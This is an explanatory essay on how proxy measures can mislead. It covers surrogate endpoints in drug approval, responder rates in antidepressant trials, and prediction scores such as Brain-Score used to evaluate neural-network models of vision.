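- The drug has other effects that have nothing to do with the disease process.

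They consider the last explanation usually the most plausible. Sodium fluoride, for example, came into wide use against osteoporosis because it stimulates bone growth. In a four-year trial with 202 women, it increased the mineral density of the lower spine by 35 per cent. But the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but also more brittle.

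Relying on a surrogate can also lead researchers to reject a good drug. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get severe infections because their white blood cells engulf bacteria without killing them. Researchers hoped that interferon gamma would help the cells kill bacteria, and at first planned a short trial to measure only this. They then decided to run the trial for longer and count infections. The drug cut serious infections by 70 per cent but had no detectable effect on how well the cells killed bacteria in laboratory tests.

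### Surrogates that held up

Blood pressure has been a good surrogate for at least one treatment. In a large American programme for people with mild hypertension, treatment that began with diuretics, which make the body lose salt and water, reduced deaths by 17 per cent. A later trial in older people confirmed that low-dose diuretics prevented strokes and heart attacks. Fleming and DeMets accept blood pressure as a reliable surrogate for low-dose diuretics, but warn that it could be misleading for a new type of drug, which might have harmful effects of its own.

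A doctor who knows only that a treatment lowers cholesterol cannot tell whether it will reduce total deaths, because the effect can depend on the type of drug. In 50 trials of older drugs, diets and other treatments, cholesterol fell by an average of 10 per cent and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9 per cent. But deaths from other causes rose by 24 per cent, so total deaths rose by 1 per cent. A later Scandinavian trial found that simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25 per cent and total deaths by 30 per cent.

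To judge a surrogate, researchers have to compare its results with patients' outcomes across many trials. Fleming reviewed 16 trials of early HIV drugs that measured CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The CD4 count improved significantly in 7 of the 8 trials in which the drug delayed AIDS or death, and in 6 of the 8 trials in which it did not. The likelihood ratio for a significant improvement is (7/8)/(6/8), or about 1.2. If a drug had a 50 per cent chance of delaying AIDS or death, a significant improvement in the CD4 count would raise that chance only to about 54 per cent.

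### Tumour response rate

The most common surrogate used in recent cancer drug approvals is the objective response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrink by at least a set amount. Fleming and DeMets describe a typical rule from the 1990s, in which a complete response meant that the tumour was no longer visible and a partial response meant that its volume had fallen by at least half. Like the share of "responders" in antidepressant trials, the rate depends on a cut-off, so a tumour that shrinks by 49 per cent counts the same as one that doesn't shrink at all.

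Scans can show a response within months. Tumours also rarely shrink this much without treatment, so researchers often run single-arm trials, in which every patient gets the drug and there is no control group. These trials need fewer patients. They can show that a drug acts on tumours, but not whether patients live longer than they would have without it.

Brian Shkabari and colleagues studied 385 FDA approvals of drugs for adults with solid tumours, in research published in July 2026. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports how the evidence changed:

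| Share of approvals based on | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 10% | 42.6% |
| Progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
| Overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |

Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and overall survival is the time until the patient dies of any cause. The share of approvals that relied on single-arm trials rose from 12.9 to 37.2 per cent. Chemotherapy also fell from 40 to 3.9 per cent of approvals, so some of the shift may be due to what companies were developing and not only to what the FDA would accept.

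A drug can be approved even if most patients' tumours don't respond to it. The Journal for Clinical Studies describes research on 85 approved uses of cancer drugs, in which the median response rate was 41 per cent. Fourteen of the approvals were based on response rates below 20 per cent.

### Response and survival

Patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer than patients whose tumours don't. This patient-level correlation could arise even if shrinking a tumour had no effect on survival. Patients with less aggressive cancers might be more likely to respond and would live longer anyway. Patients also have to survive until a scan to be counted as responders.

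A trial-level correlation is better evidence. Researchers plot many randomised trials as points, with each drug's effect on the surrogate along one axis and its effect on survival along the other. If the points lie close to a line, drugs that improve the surrogate more also tend to extend life more.

Kim and Prasad (2016), in *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points*, looked for evidence that surrogates predicted survival in 55 approvals that the FDA had based on them from 2009 to 2014. Of these, 25 were accelerated approvals, which are provisional, and all but one of those relied on response rate. Kim and Prasad found trial-level studies for only four of the 25. All four reported a correlation of 0.7 or less, which means the surrogate explained at most about half of the variation in the drugs' effects on survival. For 14 of the 25, they found no formal analysis of any kind.

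The 30 regular approvals relied mostly on progression-free survival or similar measures. Half had a trial-level study, but only three of those studies found a correlation of at least 0.85. Correlations also vary by cancer and drug type, so a surrogate that works for one combination may fail for another.

In *Assessing Correlation between Surrogate Endpoints and Overall Survival for Oncology Clinical Trials*, Chu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used data from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. They also found that, at the patient level, overall survival was consistently more closely related to progression-free survival than to tumour response. The link between response and survival was strongest in melanoma, and stronger for immunotherapy than for chemotherapy. At the trial level, the closest relationship was between the two surrogates, so drugs that shrank more tumours also tended to delay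 progression, but this is only indirect evidence about survival.

A large improvement in response rate can make almost no difference to survival. In a combined analysis of trials involving nearly 1,400 patients with advanced bowel cancer, adding leucovorin to the standard drug fluorouracil raised the response rate from 11 to 23 per cent, but the death rates were almost the same, with a relative risk of 0.97. Part of the reason may be that only 12 more patients in every 100 responded, so even if each of these responses had added six months of life, the average gain would have been about three weeks. Many responses are also partial or brief, and toxic treatment can shorten patients' lives whether or not they respond.

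### Accelerated approval and its critics

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992 to get drugs for serious diseases to patients sooner. A company has to show an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit, and must then run a confirmatory trial. In 2008 the FDA granted bevacizumab accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer because the drug had markedly lengthened progression-free survival. Later trials found a smaller delay in progression, no improvement in overall survival and serious side effects, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011.

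In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024), Liu, Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, each with at least five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them and did not for 19. The other 7 had no result yet. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, 63 per cent of the 46 had received regular approval. That is 29 uses, so at least 9 gained regular approval without a confirmatory trial showing either benefit.

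Some confirmatory trials measured a surrogate again. Of all 48 uses that the FDA had converted to regular approval by 2023, 19 were converted on the basis of overall survival, 21 on progression-free survival, and seven on response rate, sometimes together with how long the responses lasted. One conversion followed a negative trial. According to Advisory Board (2024), none of the conversions from 2013 to 2020 relied on response rate, but 37 per cent of those from 2021 to 2023 did. Measuring response again can show that the first result wasn't luck, but it doesn't make the connection between response and survival any more certain.

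In *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*, the trade publication BioCentury objected strongly to the 2024 study and its press coverage, arguing mainly that a trial's failure to show longer survival doesn't prove that a drug is useless. A confirmatory trial may enrol too few patients, lose patients when another treatment becomes available, or test the drug for a different use. The FDA had also never required longer survival for regular approval. FDA officials had published a more favourable count in 2018, in which 55 per cent of 93 accelerated approvals had completed their confirmatory requirements. But Mezher (2018) reports in *Accelerated Approval in Oncology* that only 29 per cent of the completed studies had used overall survival as their endpoint, so the two counts applied different standards.

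Later treatment can also hide a real survival benefit. Suppose patients live 12 months on average without a drug and 18 months with it. If 80 per cent of the control group take the drug once their cancer has grown, and gain 5 months each, the control group's average survival rises to 16 months. The measured benefit falls from 6 months to 2, which a trial of ordinary size could easily miss.

Kim and Prasad doubt that such crossover explains most of the disappointing results. In their sample, patients had crossed over in 4 of the 10 cases where a survival benefit later appeared and in 8 of the 15 where none did. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. They add that crossover can just as well hide that a drug has no benefit or does harm much later.

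BioCentury's best example is imatinib, a drug for chronic myelogenous leukaemia. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2001 and regular approval two years later on the basis of progression-free survival. No randomised trial was designed to show that it extends life, yet the disease went from usually fatal to manageable, a change large enough to be convincing without a control group. The article's other main example, multiple myeloma, is weaker. Survival after diagnosis has risen from about two years to ten while the FDA approved 17 new drugs, but we can't tell from this improvement which of the 17 contributed to it.

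Some patients might die before survival results are available. From 2012 to 2020, accelerated approval gave 178,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, earlier access to cancer drugs, according to ecancer's *Accelerated cancer drug approvals deliver limited survival gains at high cost* (2025). Fewer than half of the drugs later turned out to extend life. In a study of people with breast cancer, described in NBCC's *In JAMA* (2026), many accepted more uncertainty when they were near the end of life or had no alternative. Certainty mattered more to them when other treatments were available, as RAPS reports.

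The FDA has been giving survival more attention. In 2022 it began Project Endpoint to study how early measures relate to later ones such as overall survival, and in 2023 it held a workshop with cancer researchers and statisticians on measuring survival in trials. Al-Faruque reports that the agency has since updated its guidance on accelerated approval, confirmatory trials and the assessment of survival. A randomised trial can use response as its main endpoint and still compare deaths, which would give some warning if a drug increased them, as encainide did. A single-arm trial has no control group, so an excess of deaths is much harder to recognise.

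## The share of "responders" in antidepressant trials

Like cancer researchers, psychiatrists who test antidepressants count the patients who respond to treatment. They usually measure depression with the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which Max Hamilton published in 1960. A clinician interviews the patient and scores 17 items, such as low mood, guilt, poor sleep and weight loss, for a total between 0 and 52. A responder is usually a patient whose total falls by at least half during the trial.

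Suppose that 50 per cent of patients respond to a drug and 40 per cent to a placebo. The drug may have helped ten patients in every hundred a great deal and done nothing for the others. Or it may have helped every patient slightly, enough to move ten in every hundred past the cutoff for counting as a responder.

In an invented trial, every patient starts with a score of 25, so a responder has to improve by at least 12.5 points. Drug A improves every patient's score by 2 points more than a placebo would. Drug B has no effect on nine patients in ten. The rest would improve by only 1.5 points on average on placebo, but they improve by another 20 points on the drug.

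| | Placebo | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement | 10.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Responders | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Standard deviation of improvement | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Patients who improve by 19 to 24 points | 10% | 13% | 20% |

(The figures assume that improvement on placebo follows a bell curve, and that the patients whom Drug B helps would otherwise have ended between 1 point worse and 4 points better.)

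The difference between these explanations matters to doctors. Drug A might not be worth its side effects for any patient, whereas Drug B would be worth trying on many patients until someone learns how to identify those it helps.

### How far a small shift can move the rate

Moncrieff and Kirsch (2005), in *Efficacy of antidepressants in adults*, argued that response rates make small effects look large. They were criticising NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments. NICE had judged the average effect of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a widely used group of antidepressants, too small to be clinically important. It recommended them anyway because of response and remission rates, which were calculated from the same symptom scores. NICE had also warned that splitting a scale in two "creates an artificial boundary" between patients who are often hard to tell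 apart.

Moncrieff and Kirsch gave a hypothetical example in which patients must improve by at least 12 points to count as responders. The average improvement is only 1 point greater on the drug than on placebo, yet 50 per cent of patients respond to the drug and 32 per cent to the placebo. They returned to the argument in *Clinical trials and the response rate illusion* (2007), noting that a difference in response rates reflects how many people treatment moved past the threshold, not how many improved. A patient classed as a "non-responder" may still have improved substantially.

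The example works only if patients differ very little from one another. If half the patients on the drug respond, the average improvement on the drug must be 12 points, so the average on placebo is 11. For 32 per cent to respond on placebo, the cut-off must be about 0.47 standard deviations above the placebo average. That distance is 1 point, so the standard deviation is 1/0.47, or about 2.1 points. Nearly everyone on the drug would then improve by between 8 and 16 points, and practically nobody would get worse.

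Real patients vary far more. *On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* (Volkmann, Volkmann and Müller, 2020) puts the standard deviation of improvement on placebo at 7.66 points. In trials that companies submitted to the FDA, about 12 per cent of patients on a drug and 16 per cent on placebo did not improve at all. With a standard deviation of 8, a shift of 1 point gives response rates of 50 and 45 per cent, rather than 50 and 32. A gap of 18 percentage points would need an average difference of about 3.7 points, more than the 3 points NICE required for clinical importance.

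So Moncrieff and Kirsch greatly exaggerated how much a cut-off can magnify a small effect, but their basic point holds. *Guidelines for the pharmacological acute treatment of major depression* reports that recent meta-analyses found response rates of about 50 per cent on antidepressants and 40 per cent on placebo. A uniform shift of 2 points on the Hamilton scale, like that of Drug A, would produce exactly this gap. The rates therefore give no reason to think that a minority of patients benefit greatly, though they don't rule this out. The German treatment guideline had relied on older reviews with a gap of about 25 percentage points, which would require a shift of about 5 points on the scale.

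Researchers disagree about the average difference. In 2008 Kirsch and colleagues calculated 1.8 points from 35 trials by averaging all the drug groups and all the placebo groups separately. Horder, Matthews and Waldmann, in *Placebo, Prozac and PLoS*, compared the two groups within each trial before averaging, and got 2.7 points from the same data. With a standard deviation of 8, these differences correspond to gaps in response rates of about 9 and 13 percentage points.

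Cutting the scale in two also loses information, because an improvement of 13 points counts the same as one of 25. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting Drug A's effect, a trial would need about 250 patients per group if it compared average scores, and about 385 if it compared the shares of responders. Drug A's advantage also depends on the cut-off. If a responder had to improve by 20 points, the advantage would shrink from 10 percentage points to less than 6. A company that set the cut-off after seeing its results could pick the most flattering one, but regulators accept a standard definition, a fall of 50 per cent, which leaves less room for this. Even with a cut-off fixed in advance, the share of responders could not distinguish Drug A from Drug B.

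### The shape of the distribution

The two invented drugs differ in how many patients improve by 19 to 24 points. Researchers can look for a bulge like this in the scores with a mixture model, which treats them as a blend of several bell curves and estimates the position and size of each.

In 2011 researchers writing in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* modelled the results of 1,357 patients from five company-sponsored trials of the SSRI escitalopram. These trials used another scale, the Montgomery–Åsberg, which runs from 0 to 60. The model assumed that patients either benefited or did not, and that the drug could change only how many benefited. It estimated that 58 per cent benefited on escitalopram and 39 per cent on placebo, and that scores differed by about 16 points between patients who benefited and those who did not. On this account, the drug's average advantage of 3 points over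 placebo came from 19 per cent of patients, who each improved by about 16 points more than they would have on placebo.

The mixture model fitted the data much better than a single bell curve shifted by the drug. The single curve predicted response rates of 48 per cent on the drug and 35 per cent on placebo, the mixture predicted 52 and 37, and the actual rates were 54 and 37. But some depressed people recover without a drug, so even a placebo group may have two humps. A model in which the drug moved both humps by 3 points might also fit better than the single curve, but the comparison did not include such a model. When the researchers applied their mixture model to a trial in older patients in which escitalopram had no effect, it still found two groups, about 12 points apart. The groups were nearly the same size on drug and placebo, as they should be when a drug has no effect, but their existence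 was not evidence that the drug worked.

A much larger analysis, co-authored by Kirsch and published in the *BMJ* in 2022, did allow the curves' positions to differ between drug and placebo. It covered 73,388 participants in 232 placebo-controlled trials submitted to the FDA from 1979 to 2016, whether or not the results were favourable. The researchers converted all scores to the Hamilton scale and found average improvements of 9.8 points on the drugs and 8.0 on placebo. Three overlapping curves fit the results best.

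| Type of response | Average improvement | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 16.0 points | 24.5% | 9.6% |
| Non-specific | 8.9 points | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Minimal | 1.7 points | 12.2% | 21.5% |

Letting the curves have different averages for drug and placebo did not improve the fit. The researchers concluded that about 15 per cent of patients get a substantial benefit that a placebo would not have given them. This is better evidence for something like Drug B than any response rate is, but it assumes that the three curves correspond to real kinds of patient.

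Meyerson, Pieper and Hoyle (2023), in *Use of Quantile Treatment Effects Analysis to Describe Antidepressant Response*, suspect that the curves are a statistical artefact. Using the same FDA data, they compared the drug and placebo groups percentile by percentile among the 57,313 participants with a starting score of at least 20. The median improvement was 46.7 per cent on a drug and 33.3 per cent on placebo. The drug group improved more at every percentile they examined, from the 5th to the 95th, by 3 to 14 percentage points.

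This shows that antidepressants help everyone a little only if patients would have had the same rank on placebo, so that someone in the middle of the drug group would also have been in the middle of the placebo group. Drug B violates this assumption, because the patients it helps move from near the bottom to near the top. Yet it too would improve every percentile from about the 8th to the 95th. Meyerson and colleagues tested the assumption with the one patient characteristic they had, initial severity, and found no violation, but they say the test can't prove that the assumption holds. They think the truth may lie between their estimates and those of the 2022 analysis.

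### Why equal variances do not settle the matter

Several groups tried a simpler test, comparing how much scores varied on the drug and on placebo. If a drug helps some patients much more than others, this should add to the ordinary variation between patients, so scores should vary more on the drug. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* (Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan, 2020) compared the variation in 222 trials with 61,144 patients. The ratio of the drug group's standard deviation to the placebo group's was 0.98 for final scores and 1.00 for improvement. Volkmann and colleagues found a ratio of 1.01 in 169 trials with 58,687 patients.

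According to the NHS's *Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants*, one group's 2020 paper found that responses varied 14 per cent more on antidepressants than on placebo. Mad in America, a website critical of psychiatric drugs, reported that the journal retracted the paper in June 2020. In a new version with 91 trials and 18,965 participants, also titled *Individual Differences in Response to Antidepressants*, Maslej, Furukawa and colleagues (2021) found no evidence of greater variability. According to the NHS summary of the new version, it was the fifth meta-analysis of the same data set, so the agreement among the five is weaker evidence than agreement among separate data sets would be.

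Equal spread is what Drug A would produce, but the table shows that Drug B can produce it too. The variances are related by

variance on drug = variance on placebo + variance of the effect + 2 × (covariance of the effect and improvement on placebo)

The variance on placebo is 8², or 64. Drug B's effect is 20 points for a tenth of patients and zero for the rest, so the effect has a variance of 36. But the patients it helps are those who would have improved very little on placebo, so the covariance between the effect and improvement on placebo is negative, at −18. The variance on drug B is therefore 64 + 36 − (2 × 18) = 64, the same as on placebo.

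Volkmann and colleagues calculated how much a drug's effect could vary between patients if the ratio were 1.02, the upper end of their estimate. If the effect is unrelated to how a patient would do on placebo, its standard deviation can be at most 1.5 points, which all but rules out a minority with a large benefit. With a correlation of −0.4 the limit rises to 6.5 points, and with a perfect negative correlation to 15.5. The 2022 mixture model also fits these results. Its three curves imply standard deviations of about 7.4 points on the drugs and 7.3 on placebo, a ratio of 1.02, even though large responses are two and a half times as common on the drugs.

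Volkmann and colleagues think a strong negative correlation is unlikely, and prefer a nearly constant effect as the simplest explanation. In their simulation, some patients had to get worse for others to gain so much, but this isn't always necessary, since Drug B harms nobody. Some negative correlation is also to be expected, because a patient who would have recovered on placebo has few points left to lose. Assumptions about the correlation can affect a study's conclusion. *Understanding variability* reports that one team studying antipsychotics first assumed that drug and placebo effects were positively correlated, and found less variable responses on the drugs than on placebo. The team later found evidence that the correlation was negative, and when it reanalysed the same 17,202 people, it found more variable responses on the drugs.

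Munkholm and colleagues recommend a different kind of trial, in which each patient takes both the drug and the placebo. Each patient would do this more than once, because a single difference between the two might only reflect a good or bad month. This is hard with depression, since an episode that has lifted may not return in time for the next round. Meyerson and colleagues suggest giving everyone a placebo for about six weeks and then randomly assigning all of them to drug or placebo. They predict that patients who partly improved during the first stage would gain most from the drug. If antidepressants resemble Drug B, the patients who hardly improved during that stage should gain most instead.

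Researchers who want to predict which patients will do well still often use the 50 per cent line. *Prediction of depression treatment outcome from multimodal data* explains that using it makes results comparable with earlier work and, unlike remission, does not depend on how ill patients were at the start. These are practical advantages, but 40 of every 50 responders to either invented drug would have responded to a placebo. A computer model that identified responders perfectly would therefore mostly find people who would have improved anyway.

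### The total score and the depressed-mood item

A 2-point fall in the Hamilton total can also mean different things. Moncrieff and Kirsch point out that seven of the 17 items concern sleep and anxiety, so a sedative could lower the total by 2 points or more without any specific effect on depression. The total can also hide a benefit, because antidepressants can disturb sleep, digestion and sexual interest, and the scale counts these disturbances as symptoms. A drug that took 3 points off low mood and guilt but added 1 point for insomnia would lower the total by only 2 points. Psychiatry at the Margins' *The Case for Antidepressants in 2022* sets out the view that the total may be good enough to show that a drug beats placebo, but not by how much.

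Some researchers therefore look separately at the item for depressed mood, which a clinician scores from 0 to 4. *A mega-analysis of fixed-dose trials reveals dose-dependency and a rapid onset* pooled trials of citalopram, paroxetine and sertraline, and found that higher doses sometimes reduced depressed mood more than lower ones, by about 0.26 to 0.41 standard deviations. Better sleep can't directly lower the score on this item, though it can lower the total. But higher doses may also have more noticeable side effects, which could reveal who is taking the drug and raise patients' and clinicians' expectations. The 2022 analysis offers some evidence against that explanation, because drugs with especially noticeable effects, such as mirtazapine and trazodone, did not have larger average benefits.

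A single item with five possible scores is a coarse measure, and depression involves more than low mood. Poor sleep can be among a patient's worst symptoms, so relieving it helps the patient even if it isn't a specific antidepressant effect. Researchers who choose an item after a trial may also choose the one on which the drug happened to do best. *Item-based analysis of the effects of duloxetine in depression* avoids some of these problems by comparing every item, using patient data from 15 trials of duloxetine and 28 of SSRIs. This comparison can show whether drugs with similar total scores relieve different symptoms.

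The total depression score may also be the wrong measure for finding patients who benefit unusually well. Thistle reports in *Findings dispute personalizing antidepressant treatment based total depression scores* that Maslej's group warned there may be no biomarker that tracks everything the total combines. The group suggested looking for variable responses in specific symptoms, such as suicidality.

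## Prediction scores for models of the brain and mind

Neuroscientists use deep neural networks as models of vision. These networks are computer programs that pass an image through many layers of simple units and learn from examples to name the objects in it. Researchers show the same images to a network and to a monkey or a person, and score the network by how well its activity predicts the monkey's brain activity or the person's answers. Many treat the highest-scoring network as the best model of vision.

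Brain-Score is an influential public leaderboard for models of the brain. One of its main tests uses recordings of responses to images in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region that helps monkeys and people recognise objects. For each layer of a network, Brain-Score finds the weighted sums of unit activity that best reproduce the neurons' responses to some of the images. It then uses the best layer to predict responses not used in the fitting, and combines the result with those of other neural and behavioural tests.

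### The objection to prediction scores

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) object in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that such scores don't test hypotheses about how vision works. In one of the studies behind Brain-Score, monkeys saw objects in many sizes, positions and orientations. Another compared photographs with line drawings to find out how much networks rely on shape. Brain-Score averages over all these conditions, so we can't tell from its results whether a network recognises a cat by its outline or its fur.

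A controlled experiment can reveal that a network relies on different features than people do, even if it predicts neural responses well. If an image combines the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people call it a cat, whereas many networks classify it by its texture. Shape and texture usually occur together in ordinary photographs, so a network that uses texture can still predict neurons that respond to shape. Bowers and colleagues compare this to a digital clock, which can perfectly predict the position of a mechanical clock's hands although it works in an entirely different way.

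Marin Dujmović and colleagues added small patches of pixels to photographs so that the position of the patch gave away the type of object, and trained a network that learned to rely on the patches. They then measured whether the network and a monkey's inferotemporal cortex treated the same pairs of images as similar. For some patch positions, the network scored about as well as networks trained on normal photographs. They had chosen those positions to match the monkey data, so the experiment shows that a badly wrong model can score well, but not how often this happens.

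The rankings also depend on which test is used. Brain-Score had two tests for the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images, and networks' scores on the two correlated at only 0.42. One network ranked in the top 10 on one test and outside the top 110 on the other.

In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) reply for the Brain-Score community that the critics offer no better model and would have researchers build a separate model for each phenomenon. They also plan to add new comparisons between models and people. Their reply gives a good reason to have a shared set of tests, but those tests could include controlled experiments and report each condition separately.

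Wichmann et al. (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that current networks fail many psychological tests but expect later networks to pass them. For example, networks used to rely on texture, and some now rely more on shape, as people do. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks networks can never be good models of vision. But it doesn't justify relying on the average score, because researchers needed experiments that separated shape from texture to discover both the problem and the improvement.

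### Model recovery

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether a prediction score could identify the right model given enough data. They used model recovery, which means generating artificial data from a known model and checking whether the usual analysis identifies that model.

They started with a large set of human judgments. In each trial, a person saw three photographs of objects and chose the odd one out. Two people who see the same three photographs agree only about two-thirds of the time.

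A network represents each photograph as a list of numbers, the activity of the units in its final layer. The researchers multiply these numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights, W, which can strengthen, weaken or mix them. The similarity S between two photographs is the sum of the products of their transformed numbers. The probability that the model chooses photograph a from a, b and c is then

P(a) = e^(S_bc/T) / (e^(S_ab/T) + e^(S_ac/T) + e^(S_bc/T))

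The model therefore tends to choose whichever photograph is not part of the most similar pair. A higher T makes its choices more random.

The study had five steps:

1. Avitan and Golan fitted W separately for each of 20 networks, using 4.5 million human judgments.
2. They adjusted T so that each network's simulated choices varied as much as people's.
3. They picked one network as the source and used its probabilities to generate artificial choices.
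4. They fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch, including the source.
5. They tested which network best predicted artificial choices about new images. Recovery succeeded if the source came first.

They ran 600 simulations for each of 18 amounts of data, using every network as the source 30 times. Guessing would have identified the source 5 per cent of the time.

| Artificial choices used for fitting | How often the source came first |
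|---|---|
| A few thousand | Less than 20% |
| 100,000 | Less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | Less than 80% |

If all 20 networks were equally likely to be right at the start, the winner of an experiment with 100,000 choices would be wrong more often than right.

The errors were systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP often ranked first on data generated by other networks, and four networks had an average rank worse than second on their own data. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights didn't help, and adding ten more networks lowered recovery to about 70 per cent even with the most data.

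Real experiments are harder still, because the human visual system isn't among the candidates. Several networks predicted the actual human judgments almost as well as human inconsistency allows, and none was significantly better than all the others. The 80 per cent limit applies only to this task and this set of networks, and Avitan and Golan don't claim it holds for recordings from neurons.

### Why flexible fitting hides differences

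Fitting can improve a model's predictions while making the model harder to distinguish from its rivals. In an invented example, two networks each represent a picture by two numbers, the first for whether the picture shows an animal and the second for whether it is red.

| | Red parrot | Crow | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network P | 2, 1 | 2, −1 | −2, 1 |
| Network Q | 1, 2 | 1, −2 | −1, 2 |

For network P, the similarity of the parrot and the crow is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. The other two pairs score −3 and −5, so P's most likely choice is the tomato. For network Q, the parrot and the tomato are the most similar pair, so its most likely choice is the crow. If most people choose the tomato, P predicts their choices better than Q.

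But fitting can double Q's first number and halve its second, which makes Q identical to P. Q then predicts people's choices as well as P does, so its score no longer shows that it originally gave more weight to colour than to being an animal.

In the simulations, another network could even score higher than the source. One likely reason is that the source had to relearn its weights from limited, noisy data, while the fitting procedure penalised large changes to its original representation. A network that needed smaller changes could then predict better. Avitan and Golan found that the networks that had changed most to match human judgments were indeed harder to identify as the source.

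Comparing networks without any fitting makes them easier to tell apart, but they then predict people much less well. Skipping the fitting can also be unfair to a good model, because a network might use the same features as people but weight them slightly differently, as two people might.

### Stimuli on which models disagree

Avitan and Golan suggest choosing images on which rival models disagree, which applies Platt's strong inference to neural networks. With T set to 5, the unfitted network P chooses the tomato 67 per cent of the time and Q chooses it 20 per cent. Each time a person picks the tomato, the evidence therefore favours P by about 3.3 to 1, and four independent tomato choices give about 120 to 1. If the pictures were two red parrots and a grey stone, both networks would choose the stone 79 per cent of the time, so no number of answers would distinguish P from Q.

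Real networks rarely become identical after fitting, so researchers can look for images on which the fitted versions still disagree. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an experiment in which a network seemed to classify objects as well as people did. The experimenters then rearranged the parts of each object, for example by moving a part from above another to below it. People changed their classifications and the network did not, which suggests that it had relied on the parts alone.

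Error Statistics also quotes researchers who say such tests are scarce because peer review rewards studies that emphasise similarities between networks and people. If they are right, researchers have a reason to choose images on which networks and people agree, and doing so would make the scores even less informative.

Organisers of prediction contests can make their tests harder by using unfamiliar material. *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge* (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) gave contestants brain scans of four people watching the sitcom *Friends* and several films. The winner was decided only by how well the contestants' models predicted the same people's responses to other films. Predictions from the organisers' simple model had an average correlation of 0.20 with brain activity for a new season of *Friends*, but only 0.09 for the other films. A test like this can expose a model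 that works only on familiar material. But the new films differed from the old ones in many ways, so a low score alone doesn't show what the model got wrong.

### Equal predictions, different explanations

To learn what people rely on when they make judgments, some researchers examine a network that predicts those judgments. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested this approach using ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. They adapted six existing networks to predict the ratings, then used heatmaps to show which parts of an image most affected each prediction.

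The same people had also rated the images' quality, and those ratings correlated with their authenticity ratings at 0.84. A network could therefore predict authenticity fairly well by tracking quality alone.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity | Correlation with quality | Correlation with authenticity after removing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

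If VGG19 tracked only quality, its correlation with authenticity should be about 0.63 × 0.84 = 0.53, close to the actual 0.56. For EfficientNetB3, the same calculation gives 0.39, well below the actual 0.50. So VGG19 predicted authenticity better overall, but only EfficientNetB3 clearly captured something specific to it.

When the researchers retrained the same type of network, its heatmaps usually stayed similar, but heatmaps from different types agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. With a method that masked small parts of each image, the average correlation between types was near zero, except between the two closely related VGG networks. Some of this disagreement may come from the heatmap methods, which can be noisy. But a psychologist who examined only one type of network could get a consistent answer that differed from the one another type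 would give. Averaging the predictions of 60 trained networks raised the correlation with authenticity to 0.73, higher than for any single type, but this doesn't show which cues people use.

### Better AI and worse models of vision

For several years, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects in photographs, also tended to be better at predicting the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that once networks passed about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, more accurate ones predicted the responses worse. The best models at that point explained about half of the variation in the responses.

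Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal in other recordings from monkeys. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that named objects more accurately than people did, predicted these recordings no better than a small network from 2019.

A falling prediction score is weak evidence on its own if such scores can't reliably identify good models. But Linsley and colleagues also measured more directly how the networks recognised objects. In an online game, people had marked the parts of images that they found most useful for recognising the objects shown. The researchers compared these parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decisions. As the networks became more accurate, the match improved up to a point and then got worse, as they relied more on features such as background textures.

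They also trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, and these networks predicted the monkeys' neurons better. This is stronger evidence than another correlation because the researchers changed what the networks relied on and measured the effect. It also suggests that neural prediction scores contain some information about how a network processes images, even if they can't reliably identify the best model.

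ImageNet accuracy is a case of proxy failure. It was once a useful guide to which networks resembled the brain, but it stopped being one as engineers kept raising it for their own purposes. In model recovery, by contrast, the prediction scores failed to identify the source model even though nobody had tried to inflate them.

### The case for prediction

A correct theory of vision should at least predict what people see, and many theories that seemed easy to understand predicted neural activity poorly. Gifford and colleagues add that comparing the scores of different networks can suggest new hypotheses. Researchers can also easily run thousands of experiments on a network that predicts well, then test the most interesting results on real brains. Prediction is enough for some purposes, since an engineer building a device to read brain signals may not need to know why its predictions work.

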